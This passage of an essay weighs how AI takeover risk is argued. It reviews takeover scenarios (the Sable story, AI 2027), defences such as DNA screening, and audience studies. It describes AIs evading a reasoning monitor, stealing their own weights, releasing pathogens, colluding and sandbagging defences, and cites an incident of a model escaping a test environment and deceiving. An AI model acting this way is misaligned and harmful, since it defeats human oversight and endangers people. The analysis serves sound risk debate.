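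It's unreasonable to insist on the exact sequence of steps by which an AI would win, because every added step makes the story less likely to come true. A critic who keeps asking for more detail and then dismisses the result as far-fetched has set a test that even a true forecast would fail.

An advocate can reasonably decline to name the AI's route, but should still say which abilities it would need, what it would have to get hold of, and what evidence would make a takeover look less likely. No one has to outthink a superintelligence to answer these questions. Similarly, a bank can buy a safe without knowing how the next burglar will get in, but it knows that burglars exist, roughly what tools they have and how often they succeed.

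### From a route to a defence

An advocate might pass all of these tests and still leave listeners wondering what to do. One contributor to an online forum described how the conversation tends to go. Someone asks how exactly an AI would kill everyone, and hears that the details don't matter because Magnus Carlsen would beat you at chess either way. If someone does offer a scenario, such as nanobots, and a critic explains why it's implausible, the critic hears that they've missed the point. The contributor proposed instead that people work out which ways of killing everyone are easiest and try to block those first.

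The post describes several published scenarios, which end in engineered diseases and drones, mould made from mirror-image molecules, missile launches, or machines using up the land, water and oxygen that people need. It acknowledges that many of them are openly fiction. The scenarios are a weak guide to which routes are likely, because writers in a small community read one another's work and may keep reusing a weapon simply because it makes a good story. But a government that doubts the scenarios would still benefit from better defences against disease.

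The forum post borrows part of its argument from Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that safety researchers have mostly tried to show that a catastrophe is conceivable, and have given little "action-relevant guidance". A listener might conclude that there is time to wait for clearer signs. (The forum contributor agreed with most of this but wasn't sure about the waiting.)

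Dubber and Lazar then give their own account of how AI could cause a disaster. They expect states to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction, partly to threaten rivals' electricity, fuel and water supplies. If one escaped control and spread copies of itself across the internet, it could be extremely hard to remove. They don't think this requires a superintelligence, and the enormous damage they describe needn't amount to a takeover.

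Their recommendations are specific because the route is specific. Governments should avoid leaking such tools or handing them to groups they can't control, and researchers should think carefully before publishing them. Defenders should develop software that spots unusual behaviour on important networks. Operators should split those networks into separate sections, keep paper copies of critical records, and make sure staff can run power and water systems by hand.

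Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that much of this is standard security advice that operators have neglected because of its cost. Some of it also depends very little on the route they named. A waterworks that people can run by hand, for example, will keep going after any kind of cyberattack, or after a storm. Software trained to notice an AI copying itself is more specific, since it helps only against an AI that spreads that way.

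Engineered pathogens have led to the most developed measures. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from companies, which can screen orders by checking whether the DNA matches anything dangerous and whether the customer is genuine. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules on screening. Senator Cotton's office lists several DNA and biotechnology companies among the bill's supporters.

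The White House's November policy already requires screening for federally funded research. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the policy requires a government standards agency to test the screening systems, whereas earlier rules relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration could change it, so NTI wants Congress to pass a law for the whole market. NTI also wants the agency to test whether screening catches AI-designed sequences.

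Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American screening rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to follow them. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) also cover other layers of defence in *Deterrence by Resilience*: continuous monitoring for outbreaks, tracing who caused one, and preparing to respond. Monitoring works the same way whether a disease comes from a laboratory, a terrorist, an AI or an animal.

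The bill doesn't show that legislators accept the argument that AI could take over. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, an announcement by an advocacy group that endorses the bill, Rocco describes the legislation as a response to fears that AI will help malicious people. The bill illustrates how naming a mechanism can get political results, and how easily the concern about an AI acting for itself can be lost.

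### An opponent who looks for another way

The unpredictable-opponent answer implies that such measures won't be enough, because a superintelligence would turn to the remaining routes. If an AI had ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, completely blocking three would lower its overall chance of success only from 65% to 52%. The measures would be worth having, particularly if they blocked the best routes, but they wouldn't make the situation safe.

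Contrary to what Dubber and Lazar suggest, an answer without a mechanism does give guidance, though the guidance is blunt. If people can't list the routes to a takeover, the remaining option is to keep the opponent from existing, at least until someone knows how to make it safe. By S.K.'s summary, the last chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book call for countries to work together to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence until researchers can reliably control its goals. Unlike the Senate bill, this proposal would slow AI development, but it wouldn't require anyone to check DNA orders.

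The two measures also need very different amounts of evidence to justify them. Screening requires suppliers to spend some money and customers some time, and it would be useful against human criminals even if no AI ever turned on people. A worldwide limit on superintelligence would delay or prevent whatever good the technology could do. Barnett, in his comment on MIRI, opposed a pause even though he didn't dismiss the danger. He expected AI to save and improve the lives of a great many people alive today, and thought a pause would hardly reduce the risk, because the main problems would appear gradually, long after people had handed over most work to AIs. S.K. starts from a similar probability of disaster but would refuse to build. They disagree about what waiting would achieve and how much good would be lost by it, and a better description of the AI's weapons wouldn't settle either question.

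Dubber and Lazar add a practical objection to bans, at least for cyber weapons. Such weapons are cheap, easy to deny and attractive to weaker countries. Inspectors can't easily verify an agreement, because revealing a method of attack makes it useless. Software also leaks and spreads in a way that uranium doesn't. Finally, a ban might make defenders complacent.

The objection is weaker against a limit on superintelligence. Training the most capable AIs takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a piece of code. But the objection becomes stronger again after training, because a finished AI is a set of files that someone can steal or publish. So any limit would have to stop the training itself.

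Governments could also find out more about how well the DNA rules work, because a tester can send a screening system trial orders and count how many it misses. Inspectors could check whether countries were obeying a limit on superintelligence, but if no takeover followed, nobody would know whether the limit had prevented one.

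## What do experiments and surveys show about how audiences respond?

No known study directly compares naming a mechanism with answering that a stronger opponent's moves can't be predicted, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could give one group a pathogen scenario and another the chess comparison, show each group a critic's reply, and ask both groups before and after how likely a takeover is. For now the evidence is indirect and comes from tests of other warnings about AI, psychology experiments on unrelated subjects, and forecasters who argued about AI for months.

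### The closest poll

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

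Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as "catastrophic tools", did best. Arguments about new and more capable beings, such as "second species", "inferiority" and "competent non-aligned agents", ranked lower. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the last of these as the argument that people will build highly competent AIs with goals of their own, which will "gain the power to achieve their goals". Like the chess comparison, it leaves out how they would do this.

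The ranking slightly favours the dangerous tools argument over the stronger opponent one, but I don't put much weight on it. Only about 45 people read each argument, and they rated a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. A commenter under *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* recalled that the arguments contained no concrete examples, so the poll may not have tested a named mechanism.

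The argument from expert opinion raised estimates of extinction risk least. The argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Another commenter suggested that this figure lowered people's estimates, because many had started higher. The average estimate in the polls was 24% and the median was 11%.

### Famous names and a real incident

Warnings from prominent people also did badly with some audiences in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script justified concern about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies.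 Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

For August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. The report calls the effect sizable but gives no figures, and the August script also differed in other ways, such as openly acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction.

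A real incident, such as a model escaping from a test, differs from both answers. It shows that AI can already do one of the things a route to takeover might require, even though the model hasn't taken over anything. A critic can still argue that the incident was minor, but not that this step is impossible.

Participants supported the six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So an advocate who wants safety rules may not need to explain to this audience how an AI would take over.

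### Concrete to whom?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to varying the mechanism. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition.

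Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This suggests that naming a weapon is better than warning about extinction in general. But the method only measures which messages people prefer. Someone could believe that AI might kill everyone and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children's safety. The themes also differ in more than whether they name a mechanism, since a message about weapons may be about people misusing AI. And members of an online panel can't ask follow-up questions, as a minister or journalist probably would.

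Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Their examples of abstract dangers include swarms of nanomachines taking people apart molecule by molecule. This example names a specific mechanism, but it is far from anything a listener has experienced. By this reasoning, an audience that remembers a pandemic should engage more with an example about a pathogen. The explanation is plausible, but the message test didn't check it, because the test compared themes rather than different mechanisms for the same disaster.

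Reading about catastrophe can change some opinions quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans for their views before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, readers saw AI's impact on society less favourably (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so these figures measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change.

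Hou and colleagues' result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the closest of their topics to takeover. That may be partly because they asked different questions about control before and after the reading. Their questions about safety testing also differed, so some of the change in those responses could come from the questions.

In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI in either human or mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Speakers who compare an AI to a chess opponent describe it in fairly human terms, so this result is some evidence that the wording alone neither helps nor hurts them much.

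### Facing a critic

In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, often after saying they had found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later rounds, estimates rose overall. The first poll was small, but the change suggests that a message tested only on people who hear no counterarguments may be less persuasive to people who do.

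Nobody answered those counterarguments, but a live speaker can respond to objections, as Soares did at Harvard in March 2026. He gave a talk of about 13 minutes on his book with Yudkowsky, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

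Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 points. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. The average rise was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 among those with a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The expert result fits titotal's worry about losing informed listeners, but two people are far too few to confirm it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been convinced by the objection that AIs trained on human writing might understand human values better. That objection is about what an AI would want, so it doesn't address how one would win.

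The audience had chosen to attend and already rated the danger far higher than most people do. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study. The survey also can't separate the effect of what he said about mechanisms from the effect of the rest of the hour. But it shows that a sympathetic audience can hear objections and still become more worried when the speaker gets to reply.

### What AI experts objected to

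A vivid scenario did no better than drier texts in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI and randomly gave each one of four readings. One was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were a summary of the dangers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, and a news article that avoided the subject of extinction.

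Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the readings. Only 87 people got past that part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Readers liked Russell's summary best. Asked what was least plausible about their reading, one person answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extending trends on a graph. These readers wanted better evidence, and neither a more detailed story nor a chess comparison would provide it.

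The survey statement closest to "how would it do that?" was that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. About 35% agreed. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from not knowing the research. Another possible explanation is that people who are already worried read more of it.

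About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of those who did were academics, so their answers are a better guide to how academics would respond than to how legislators would.

### Can a weak example spoil a strong one?

Psychologists have found that listeners sometimes average the strength of the arguments they hear instead of adding it up, so including a weak argument makes the whole case less persuasive. This is called the dilution effect, and it can work against an advocate who lists several mechanisms for an AI takeover.

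In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch ran four experiments with 566 people in total. Participants read a short text in favour of something, such as a new railway line or a health check, and rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. Some texts contained one strong argument, while others put three or four weaker arguments before it.

| Subject | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
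|---|---|---|---|
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Swimming pool renovation | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Cultural centre renovation | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |

Obermaier and Koch meant the extra arguments for the cultural centre to be weak, but participants rated them as moderate. Clearly weak arguments lowered support in all three experiments that used them, and moderate ones raised it both times. Support for the swimming pool dropped by about 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

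If the same thing happens with AI, adding nanomachines to a warning about pathogens could make it less convincing to people who find nanomachines silly. The effect depends on how strong the example seems to the audience, so the same list might persuade engineers but not voters. These findings may not apply to implausible weapons, because the weak arguments in the experiments were true but trivial, such as a free video about cholesterol. Obermaier and Koch recommend testing far-fetched arguments separately, and think such arguments might make people suspicious of the speaker.

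That suspicion can be reasonable. The forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* points out that someone who offers a very bad argument has shown poor judgement, so their best argument is more likely to have a hidden flaw.

Dilution also happens with lists of dangers. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes an experiment in which some people read an advertisement that named two major side effects of a drug, while others read one that added two minor ones. The longer list made the drug seem less dangerous and more appealing. Similarly, a speaker who warns of both human extinction and biased hiring software may make AI sound safer than one who warns only of extinction.

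Other results are less consistent. *“Top 10” reasons*, by Weaver, Hock and Garcia, found in four studies that even mildly strong reasons weakened public appeals, such as those to quit smoking or to vote. In Obermaier and Koch's experiments, however, moderate arguments helped. An overview from the Rotman School of Management describes a mock trial in which more arguments from either side persuaded people more. It also describes an experiment in which students who cared little about a campus policy found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. But Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose subjects that mattered little to their participants, and weak arguments still did harm.

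*When Less is More* includes the most relevant test, because one of its topics was AI regulation. Its first study suggested that adding a weak argument reduced persuasion, but the second did not replicate this. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against the position people already held. A sceptic who hears about nanobots might react the same way, though arguing for a regulation is different from arguing that an AI could win. On this evidence, a speaker should leave out examples that the audience will find clearly weak, but needn't avoid every extra example.

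### Explaining, refuting and comparing

Naming a mechanism may make a takeover seem more likely than it should. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a test on 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both a suspension and an invasion, yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first.

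An invasion gave the analysts an explanation for the break in relations, and a pathogen could likewise explain an AI takeover. Naming one would help an advocate persuade people, but partly through a mistake in their reasoning. An invasion of Poland was also easy to believe at the time, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same boost from a mechanism that strikes people as absurd.

Refuting a mechanism may also lower belief by less than it should. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross tested something similar in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). Some participants read firefighters' records suggesting that risk-takers were better at the job, and others read records suggesting they were worse. The experimenters then revealed that the cases were invented. Many participants still believed in the connection, especially if they had written an explanation for it. Likewise, someone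 who has worked out for themselves why nanotechnology would let an AI win may stay convinced after a chemist refutes it. This effect applies only to people who accepted the example at first.

There is less evidence about analogies. In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a child has to hire an adult to run a company. As in the chess comparison, the weaker party can't judge the stronger one's choices. Afterwards, 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But the result doesn't show whether the analogy or the rest of the article changed readers' views, or whether the concern lasted.

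No known study tests how audiences respond when a critic attacks the chess comparison, but a more general finding suggests that listeners' existing opinions would matter a lot. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports an experiment on eight political topics. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their rating about three times as much as its quality did. People who already doubt that AI is dangerous will probably readily accept that real life isn't like chess.

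### Eight weeks of argument

Most of these studies lasted less than an hour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at short-term forecasting) discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

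Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, so the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants debated online and in regular video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

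Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, which fell outside the study's definition of catastrophe.

The sceptics complained about missing mechanisms. One of them, whom the report calls Gus, wrote that "there has to be a credible method of causing extinction". Gus thought that neither nuclear war nor an engineered virus was likely to kill everyone, and that carrying out a plan could be harder than thinking of it. Others pointed to remote communities, such as a town in northern Canada reachable only by air or sea.

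The concerned participants gave both kinds of answer. One described an AI, superhuman only at breaking into computers, that copied itself and then obtained biological weapons. Another wrote, "I am just a human and can't come up with that many strategies". According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the group thought that failing to imagine a method was little reason for optimism. Neither answer persuaded the sceptics, though the debate was not designed to compare them.

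In one video call, two participants using the names Wesley and Blake drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand and thought the future could go in a vast number of unforeseen ways. Wesley asked why nearly all of those ways would leave humans alive. Wesley also compared advanced AI to a far more intelligent alien species that wanted a different atmosphere, and asked whether Blake would expect humans to survive that. Blake didn't rule out either answer. Telling a listener that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's moves may therefore have little effect unless the speaker also gives a reason to expect those moves to be harmful.

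A better explanation of how AI could kill the last survivors wouldn't have settled the disagreement either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with the concerned group seeing a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%.

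Participants also predicted what would change their minds. Nine of the 11 sceptics said they would worry more if independent testers found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Five of the seven sceptics who considered progress in lethal technologies said it would raise their estimate. Only three of the eight concerned participants who answered the same question said so, and four said it would make no difference. This fits the two answers fairly well, because people who already expect a stronger opponent to find a way have less need for someone to identify a particular weapon.

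Even so, the test result about self-copying would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by 2030. The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly and argued well, so ordinary listeners might move more easily. A politician might too, but for other reasons, such as what voters and colleagues think. Peers mattered to the forecasters as well. For both sceptics and concerned participants, one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their own peers had changed their minds.

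## Can the two answers be combined?

The two answers can support each other. *AI can win a conflict against us*, a short online explanation, compares a superintelligence to Magnus Carlsen, whose exact moves a weaker player can't predict. It adds that this kind of argument matters only if the space of possible strategies is large and complex. It then lists mechanisms an AI could use, which is some evidence that the real world is such a space. A critic who refutes one item makes the space look slightly smaller, but the argument doesn't depend on that item.

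### The argument first, then a story

Yudkowsky and Soares combined the answers at much greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* describes the book's three parts, which explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, tell a story of how everyone might die, and propose what to do. The general claim comes just before the story, in a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website, that chapter covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer.

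In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and has it work on mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 specialised chips. Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language, so an alarm that worked on earlier AIs doesn't go off. Sable then steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

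Yudkowsky and Soares called this part "One Extinction Scenario", and they write in *Resources for Part II* that it "isn't a prediction". Each choice in the plot may seem plausible, but a few such choices are enough to make the whole path unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and that they expect the real future to be much stranger. They call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They also slowed the story down, and they write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they could have skipped most of the plot by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

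Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to tell ten or a hundred stories that all end badly, but had no room. Instead, they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align with human wishes or unrealistically powerless. The invitation is fair because it asks optimists to take the same risk of being wrong about details. But they judge what is unrealistic by the arguments in the first part of their book, so a reader who rejects those arguments can reasonably be satisfied with their own happy ending.

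*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* commits more firmly to the technology at the end of the story, which includes molecular nanotechnology. It calls this technology an "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, but adds that it doesn't matter how close to the physical limits a superintelligence could get. Even so, the ending gave critics much the same target as "diamondoid bacteria" had three years earlier.

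### What reviewers did with Sable

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier mocks the "Yudkowsky classic" of tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond. But she does so in passing, and allows that other parts of the scenario sound plausible. Her main complaint is that the book's case depends on AI jumping quickly from below human ability to far above it, and the book hardly argues that this will happen. If progress is more continuous, people can study weaker AIs and get more than one try at controlling a strong one.

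Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review, she agreed that she had made the book's position sound too extreme. She still thought the scenario made no sense without a radical break between the first AI of this kind and the systems before it. This is a much better objection than one about diamond, because it applies to the "only one try" argument as well as to the plot.

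*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), the Lawfare review, used the plot to find defences. If researchers took unreadable thinking as a warning sign, Sable would struggle to hide its intentions. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for Sable to steal a copy of itself, and better security at laboratories would make it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap language models could also monitor a more capable AI's messages and memory for signs of scheming.

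Kraus found the people in the story less believable than the AI. Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Kraus thought this seriously implausible in a world where an AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that Sable leaves unsolved to avoid attention. When an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems in the Hugging Face incident, people correctly blamed the model. So Kraus was right that an AI would be a suspect, but investigators might not catch one that was better at hiding.

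*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, ignores Sable. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes any sufficiently intelligent system dangerous by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. The distinction between predicting and steering is sound, but the review's reassurance that language models "do not optimize toward goals" is outdated, since companies now use rewards to train them to carry out long tasks on their own.

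Other reviewers disliked the fiction. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but "not well developed", and describes the middle of the book as science fiction. Barnett and colleagues complained that one of the book's three parts is a story about an imaginary AI, and that so many parables made it hard for them to tell what they were supposed to rebut. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a review from the University of Texas, is more forgiving. It points out that superintelligence may never arrive and may work in unforeseeable ways, so anyone writing about it has little evidence to use.

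Collier, Kraus and the Reason reviewer all rejected or doubted the book's conclusion, but none did so by refuting a particular step of the plot. To that extent the format worked. But Yudkowsky and Soares lost some credibility with readers who expected evidence and saw a story. Professional reviewers also read the chapters around the story, but people who hear about Sable from a friend may not.

The video series AI in Context later retold the book's story and main arguments in 40 minutes. According to its list of changes to the plot, it made Sable more like current AIs to show that the danger doesn't require a major breakthrough in how AIs work. In this version, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly.

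The ending stayed the same after these changes, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, though a writer can always keep an ending the same. An AI that reasons in words is easier to monitor than one that thinks in strings of numbers, so the new version removes one reason Galvanic fails to notice and relies more on the others.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, is a detailed forecast with two endings. It has no separate chapter arguing that humanity would lose. In the worse ending, American and Chinese companies race each other, and their AIs end up under a single system called Consensus-1. By 2030 Consensus-1 has filled prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then releases several engineered diseases that spread unnoticed, and sends drones after the survivors.

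This ending deals with two of the problems RAND's team found in pathogen scenarios. The drones can reach isolated communities, and the robot factories can keep the AI running after everyone has died.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a response to the AI 2027 scenario in July 2025. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts it in full with Kokotajlo's comments. For the sake of argument, Buterin accepted the scenario's fast timeline and an AI that turns against people. He disputed only the last stage, in which the AI easily kills everyone.

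Buterin's general objection was that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

He then worked through the AI's weapons. For diseases, he estimated that transmission could be cut by cleaner air (a factor of 4), telling people immediately that they are infected (3), and simple ways of strengthening the immune system (1.5), which multiply to 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so dividing by 18 leaves 1 or fewer, and the outbreak dies out. At the low end of Buterin's range, a factor of 10, measles would still spread. The factors also multiply only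 if nearly everyone has all three protections, and a disease designed to evade the sensors that detect infection would remove much of the benefit of immediate warnings.

Buterin expected defenders to beat hackers in the long run, because a developer with a superhuman bug-finder can use it before releasing the software. He added that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. He wanted people to protect themselves from manipulation with their own AIs, running on their own devices, which would warn them when something is trying to deceive them. He thought it might be enough for politicians, officials and key programmers to have them.

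Buterin thought that a war fought with engineered diseases would be extremely dangerous even with these defences, but that a good chance of failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. He said the defences would work only if local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control run physical security, Consensus-1 can't hack them all at once, and it hasn't persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary.

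Here it is the defenders who need every condition to be met. If each of the three had an independent 70% chance, all three would be met about 34% of the time. Those would be poor odds for humanity, but they would also support Buterin's actual claim that an AI victory is "far from a slam dunk".

### Where the disagreement moved

Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, which his team had kept simple partly to save words. He also agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular plan, including a bioweapon, if a rival AI on humanity's side helped to prepare. But he doubted that such a rival would exist. He expected that by then the leading companies would have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business, and the misaligned AIs would be the ones designing the air filters. Even if there were a rival, he thought it might lose if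 it were six months behind, because the stronger AI could think of something it had missed.

That last point is the unpredictable-opponent answer, and Kokotajlo used it only after stating the conditions under which it applies. In his summary, the AIs are "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards", whereas most versions of the chess comparison mention only the superior player.

Another commenter, Abram Demski, thought an AI's real method would probably be better than any plan people could invent, and that an AI could do a poor job on whichever defence would stop it. Tom Davidson answered that poor work might give the AI away, because a company's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own list, and investigate if the AI had left out a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on whether an omission was suspicious.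 He compared them to the public today, which doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but can't agree on whether the company's behaviour is a warning sign.

Davidson also pointed out that factories and robots take years to build, so a six-month lead might not decide much. Lukas Finnveden suggested that several companies' AIs might all be misaligned and cooperate against people. Davidson wondered why none of them would instead make a deal with humans and expose the others. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked why, if defensive AI always keeps up, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage. That's a good question, but one slow defence doesn't show that others will be slow too.

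Buterin's response resembles the familiar move of picking one step and attacking it, but he didn't dismiss the danger, and he still wanted to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on advanced chips. He also concluded that building one dominant, well-behaved AI could make everyone less safe, because nobody could resist it if it turned out badly. Many advocates would dislike that conclusion, but Kokotajlo agreed with it, and with Buterin's warning against treating all openly released AI as bad. TheZvi, in *AI #125*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, calls the essay's points "Good critiques".

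Arguing about the pathogen led both sides to the more important question of whether anyone outside the leading AI's control will have AIs nearly as good. That question matters as much for a cyberattack or a robot army as for a disease, and people can track the answer by watching how far apart the leading companies are and whether they merge.

Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own scenario, with a page on defences people could start now, a page on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the defences in time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for estimates of how long a superintelligence would need to develop a given technology and what resources it would use. Such estimates would help here more than a second scenario, since Davidson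 and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether six months is a long time.

### Declining to name a method

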